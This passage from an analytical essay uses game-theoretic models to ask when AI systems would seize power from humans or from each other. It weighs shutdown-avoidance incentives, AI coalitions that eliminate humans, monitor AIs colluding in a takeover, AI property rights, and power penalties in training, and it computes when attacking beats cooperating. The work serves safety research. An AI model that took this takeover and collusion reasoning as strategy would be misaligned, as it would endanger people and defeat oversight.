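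Decisiveness, m, is harder to establish, and nobody has measured it for conflicts between AI systems. Suppose two rival AI projects hold 60% and 40% of their combined computing power. The leader wins a conflict 60% of the time at m = 1, 84% at m = 4 and 98% at m = 10.

Copies of one system may count as one agent or as many. Salib and Goldstein treat them as one if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Carlsmith warns that each copy might want power for itself, like the clones of a psychopathic egoist. In a contest for a prize of 100 at m = 1, ten copies with a shared goal spend nothing on fighting each other, while ten selfish copies spend 90 in total. An experimenter could test for this difference by offering one copy extra computing time taken from another.

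Finally, the analyst needs to know which promises each side can check. Inspectors can see a large data centre, for example, but may never find a secret copy of a system. The table gives suggested starting points.

| Setting | Starting point |
|---|---|
| One AI with its own goals, facing humans who can shut it down | The threshold for a bid for dominance |
| Two rivals that can both build up strength | The two-sided contest, with time added if a loser cannot recover |
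| Three to a handful of systems with different goals | The coalition models |
| Many systems, with courts that enforce their property and promises | A market |
| Many systems with no enforcement | The contest among many rivals |

### One system that nobody can stop

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines, as quoted by Carlsmith, as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an AI need not worry about how rivals will respond, so even modest wants become dangerous. Even the earlier agent with a threshold of 92% would bid for dominance if its chance of success were 99%.

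Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not certain, that the first superintelligent AI would have this kind of lead if capabilities rose very quickly. Slightly weaker systems would already exist, and the developer could have used them to tighten security and monitor the new system. Competing projects would have strong systems of their own.

This is a good reply, but it makes people's safety depend on those other systems. Carlsmith accepts this, and expects that avoiding a world where several AIs could together disempower humanity will be much harder than avoiding one where a single AI could do so alone.

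### Several systems: restraint, collusion and races

The hope that several AIs would restrain one another depends on balancing. A reader commenting on *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post by the economist Robin Hanson, argued that societies tamed their elites by making them compete, and that the same might work for AIs if they are plentiful and compete with each other.

The original junta model, in which the stronger side always wins, shows what this hope depends on. Suppose AI A has 40% of the total strength, AI B has 35%, and humanity, acting as a single agent, has 25%.

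| Who can make binding promises | Result | A gets | B gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No fight | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Only A and B, to each other | They eliminate humans | 53% | 47% | 0 |
| Everyone | B and humans eliminate A | 0 | 58% | 42% |

When nobody can make binding promises, distrust between the AIs protects humans, because B knows that A would turn on it next. If the AIs can make binding promises to each other, perhaps by inspecting each other's code, this protection disappears. But if humans can make them too, they become the most attractive ally, since a weaker partner takes a smaller share. Technology that lets AIs trust each other could therefore endanger people unless people can use it as well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that legal rights could help humans and AIs make credible commitments to each other. None of this would help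 if A had more than half the total strength.

Hammond and colleagues list collusion as one of three ways groups of AI systems can fail. The others are miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that is supposed to monitor another but approves behaviour it recognises as a bid for power. An overseer may help with a takeover even if it would never attempt one alone.

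Carlsmith also gives the best reply to the fear of collusion, listing what anyone who predicts it has to explain. The AIs must be able to coordinate, and doing so must be in their interest, although a deal between systems with different values usually leaves each with a smaller prize. They must also prefer this deal to one with some group of humans, a condition that B does not meet in the last row of the table.

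AIs could also disempower people without coordinating, if each stopped obeying at around the same time. Suppose five companies each face a 10% chance per year that their leading system goes rogue. If the failures are independent, at least one system goes rogue in 41% of years, but all five do in only 0.001%. If all five share a flaw that shows up under the same conditions, the chance that they all go rogue in the same year could be as high as 10%. Carlsmith considers correlated failures plausible even across companies, because companies train their systems in similar ways.

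Saklakov suggests that rivalry might also push one of two misaligned AIs to confront humans early, to get ahead of the other. But the AI that fights first also takes the first losses. In the three-way conflicts studied earlier, an agent could often do better by waiting to fight the survivor, at least when decisiveness was moderate. A race to strike first is more likely if the first AI to succeed can't be displaced afterwards.

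### Is one aggressor enough?

In January 2026, Saklakov extended the shutdown model into a game in which humans either trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because humans would expect it to fight and would shut it down first. If fighting would leave the AI worse off, peace can be an equilibrium.

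The boundary case is wrong as stated. An AI that would neither gain nor lose by fighting has no reason to change its strategy, so peace is still a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one.

A larger problem is that Saklakov keeps the chance of shutdown fixed even when humans have chosen to trust the AI. If trust instead means that humans will not shut it down, then with a reward of r per period and γ = 0.99, cooperation is worth 100r and takeover at most 99r. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, and the same holds at any γ. The obstacle in this version of the model is a commitment problem, because the AI may not believe that humans will keep it switched on.

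Saklakov also conjectures that if any one of several AIs would lose nothing by seizing power, every equilibrium involves some conflict. One such AI could then set off an arms race that draws in the rest.

Part of this follows from the definition of equilibrium. If an AI gains by attacking, given what the others plan to do, then universal peace is not an equilibrium. But the others can plan to resist, and Saklakov's model does not account for this because takeover always succeeds in it.

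Suppose three AIs each value cooperation at 50r, a successful takeover at 99r and a failed takeover at nothing. If one AI attacks humans and the other two do nothing, it has a 60% chance of success, so attacking is worth about 59r and it attacks. If the others help humans resist, its chance falls to 30% and attacking is worth only about 30r, so it cooperates. The others have good reason to help if a successful attacker would destroy them too, because resisting together raises their chance of survival from 40% to 70%. That is worth 15r to each, although each may be tempted to leave the work to the other.

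The same three AIs might do better by attacking together. If a joint attack had a 90% chance of success, each would expect 89r. Carlsmith's point about smaller prizes does not apply here, because the AIs want safety from shutdown, which they do not have to divide as long as they pose no threat to each other afterwards. The conjecture therefore overstates the danger from a lone aggressor and may understate the danger from a motive that all the AIs share.

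One way to remove that motive is to give AIs legal ownership of their weights, the learned numbers that determine how they behave, and of the computing power they run on, as *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes. The paper argues that in a world with several AIs, this security would stop any one of them from seeking dominance. In the example, ownership would raise the value of cooperation to 100r and end the motive to attack. It would not satisfy an AI that wants more resources, and it might give that AI a stronger position to attack from.

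### Many systems under a shared law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people should care less about the values of future AIs than about sharing a law that both sides accept. People choosing a country to retire to look for low prices and safety from theft, and do not much care how the locals answer surveys about their values. When AIs are far more capable than people, humans would be in a similar position and could live off their property. Humans would be safe if AIs used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

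Hanson applies this to later generations of AIs in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AIs and all their successors would keep certain benign values. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve specific loyalties.

One objection is that AIs could keep property law for themselves and exclude humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, guive replies that each AI would then have to fear being excluded next.

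How well property law protects humans from AIs depends on how much humans own. Suppose AIs can seize all human property, but doing so adds a probability x that property law also breaks down among the AIs. The resulting conflict would destroy half of all wealth. If humans own 20% of all wealth, the AIs gain on average from the seizure if x is below 40%. If humans own 2%, the AIs gain only if x is below 4%. A small human share is therefore safer than a large one. But x may be tiny if AIs can easily apply one rule to humans and another to themselves.

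The argument also applies only if there are many AIs with separate interests. A single AI, or a million copies with one shared goal, does not need property law to prevent internal conflict. The reader who commented on Hanson's post raised the related objection that such laws must include effective ways to prevent centralised power.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein model their argument for law as a game between humans and AIs. A company has reason to switch off or retrain an AI that shares 40% of its goals if a replacement would share 80%. The AI has reason to resist, and the state would take the company's side. Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attacker aims to disempower its opponent permanently, since an opponent that recovers would strike back. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

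| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that an assurance game or Chicken could also describe the situation.

Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI would not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Humans could then exploit the AI but not destroy it. An AI that obeys would get a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

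But this solution is fragile. It works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so the total must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division meets both conditions. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would survive a breach to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts in the ordinary way, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a one-sided attack gains the attacker.

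They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is not always true. With a discount factor γ per trade, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. To reach that threshold, an agent that trades once a day must value next year more than about 80% as much as this year, and one that trades once a month must value it more than 99% as much.

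Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so each side still has to believe that the other will keep the peace, with a probability of at least F/(F + L). F is the 1,000 it gains by attacking an attacker, and L is what it loses by attacking a peaceful side, which is the value of trade minus 5,000.

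| Discount factor per trade | Value of endless trade | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% |

Trade therefore does little to keep the peace if it is worth only slightly more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could also provide some of the missing confidence, because granting AI systems rights signals that humans intend to cooperate.

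The discount factor also has to include the risk that trade ends. If human work has a 0.1% chance each day of becoming useless to the AI (about three years of usefulness on average), γ cannot exceed 0.999 and the argument fails at these payoffs. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay useful for longer than many people assume. Even an AI that is better at every task may prefer to pay people for server maintenance if its own time is worth more elsewhere. But they accept that the trade would end if AIs were short of something that humans need to survive, such as energy.

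Rights could also make an AI rich enough to win a war it would once have lost. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict would have happened even without rights, so in their model rights at worst delay it. This follows from their assumption that the default is a prisoner's dilemma. If the default is an assurance game in which both sides are at peace, the same rights could help pay for an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

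They would reduce this danger by attaching duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They also oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, since copies that coordinate could upset the balance. Humans could also keep some means of deterring war, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

Some experts worry that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts routinely balance conflicting rights and could allow a shutdown after due process. Requiring due process might also lower the AI's risk of being shut down, which in Saklakov's model makes takeover less attractive.

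### How competition could select for selfishness

So far, the AIs' goals have been taken as given. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition could produce selfish AIs even if nobody set out to build them. Natural selection requires only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast the variants spread, and AI systems meet all three conditions. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn more and be copied more often. Companies will also tend to keep systems that are hard to switch off.

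"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system wants. Selection may therefore favour an AI that makes sacrifices for its copies, and such an AI would not be self-interested in the sense used in the models above.

Selfish AI systems can become the majority even if they spread only slightly faster than the rest. If 1% of systems are selfish and they spread 10% faster per generation, they become the majority after 49 generations. If they spread 1% faster, it takes 462 generations.

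The best reply is that people do much of the selecting. If developers and regulators withdraw more than about 9% of the selfish systems in each generation, the selfish share shrinks despite a 10% advantage. But they have to recognise selfishness to do this, and Hendrycks expects competition to reward systems that merely appear useful. Buyers may also tolerate a system that benefits them by harming someone else. Selection does not always favour aggression, however. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, extortioners lose ground once they mostly meet one another.

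### Penalising power during training

Developers can also try to limit power through training. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure another agent's power over you by how much it could reduce your total reward by choosing its worst action for one step. Each agent then learns to maximise

task reward − λ × others' power over it

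where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In one game, an agent that plays X gets 3, but its partner could cut this to 0. An agent that plays Y gets 2 whatever its partner does. If the agent gives weight λ to its partner making the cut, X is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent chooses Y when λ is above ⅓.

Li and Dennis prove that a finite game with this penalty always has an equilibrium. Nash's theorem does not guarantee one directly, because the penalty makes payoffs depend on the strategies themselves. But Li and Dennis show that the penalty is equivalent to playing a modified game in which, with probability λ, a saboteur takes over a partner for one step, and Nash's theorem applies to that game. The proof uses λ as a probability, so it covers values up to 1.

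The test of this idea uses a simulated kitchen where two agents earn a shared reward by making soup. Using a shared pot is faster, but lets one agent spoil the other's soup with a wrong ingredient. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that reduces the reward by 100,000. The table compares ordinary training with training that subtracts the penalty at every step. The power figures add up the possible damage at each step, so they can exceed the reward.

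| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | Reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | With penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive, λ = 0.0001 | Reward only | 104.7 | about 140,000 and 242,000 |
| Explosive, λ = 0.0001 | With penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The agents trained with a penalty gave up about a tenth of their reward and became much less vulnerable. Li and Dennis also tried training agents with occasional sabotage instead. This worked in the ordinary kitchen but not reliably in the explosive one, where sabotage happened too rarely for the agents to learn from it.

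When there are more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power that the others hold. A group with one partner who could lower an agent's payoff by 90 and nine who could not lower it at all gets the same score as a group of ten who could each lower it by 9. The average therefore does not show the concentration of power that the method is meant to prevent, though Li and Dennis leave open how best to combine the figures.

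The penalty creates a more serious problem when agents are self-interested. An agent is penalised for the power others have over it, so it can reduce the penalty by working independently, as in the kitchen, or by disabling the others. The second option is what Hobbes called anticipation, and the training objective rewards it. Penalising the agent's own power over others would remove this incentive. The problem could not appear in the kitchen experiments because both agents received the same reward and neither could gain by disabling a partner it needed.
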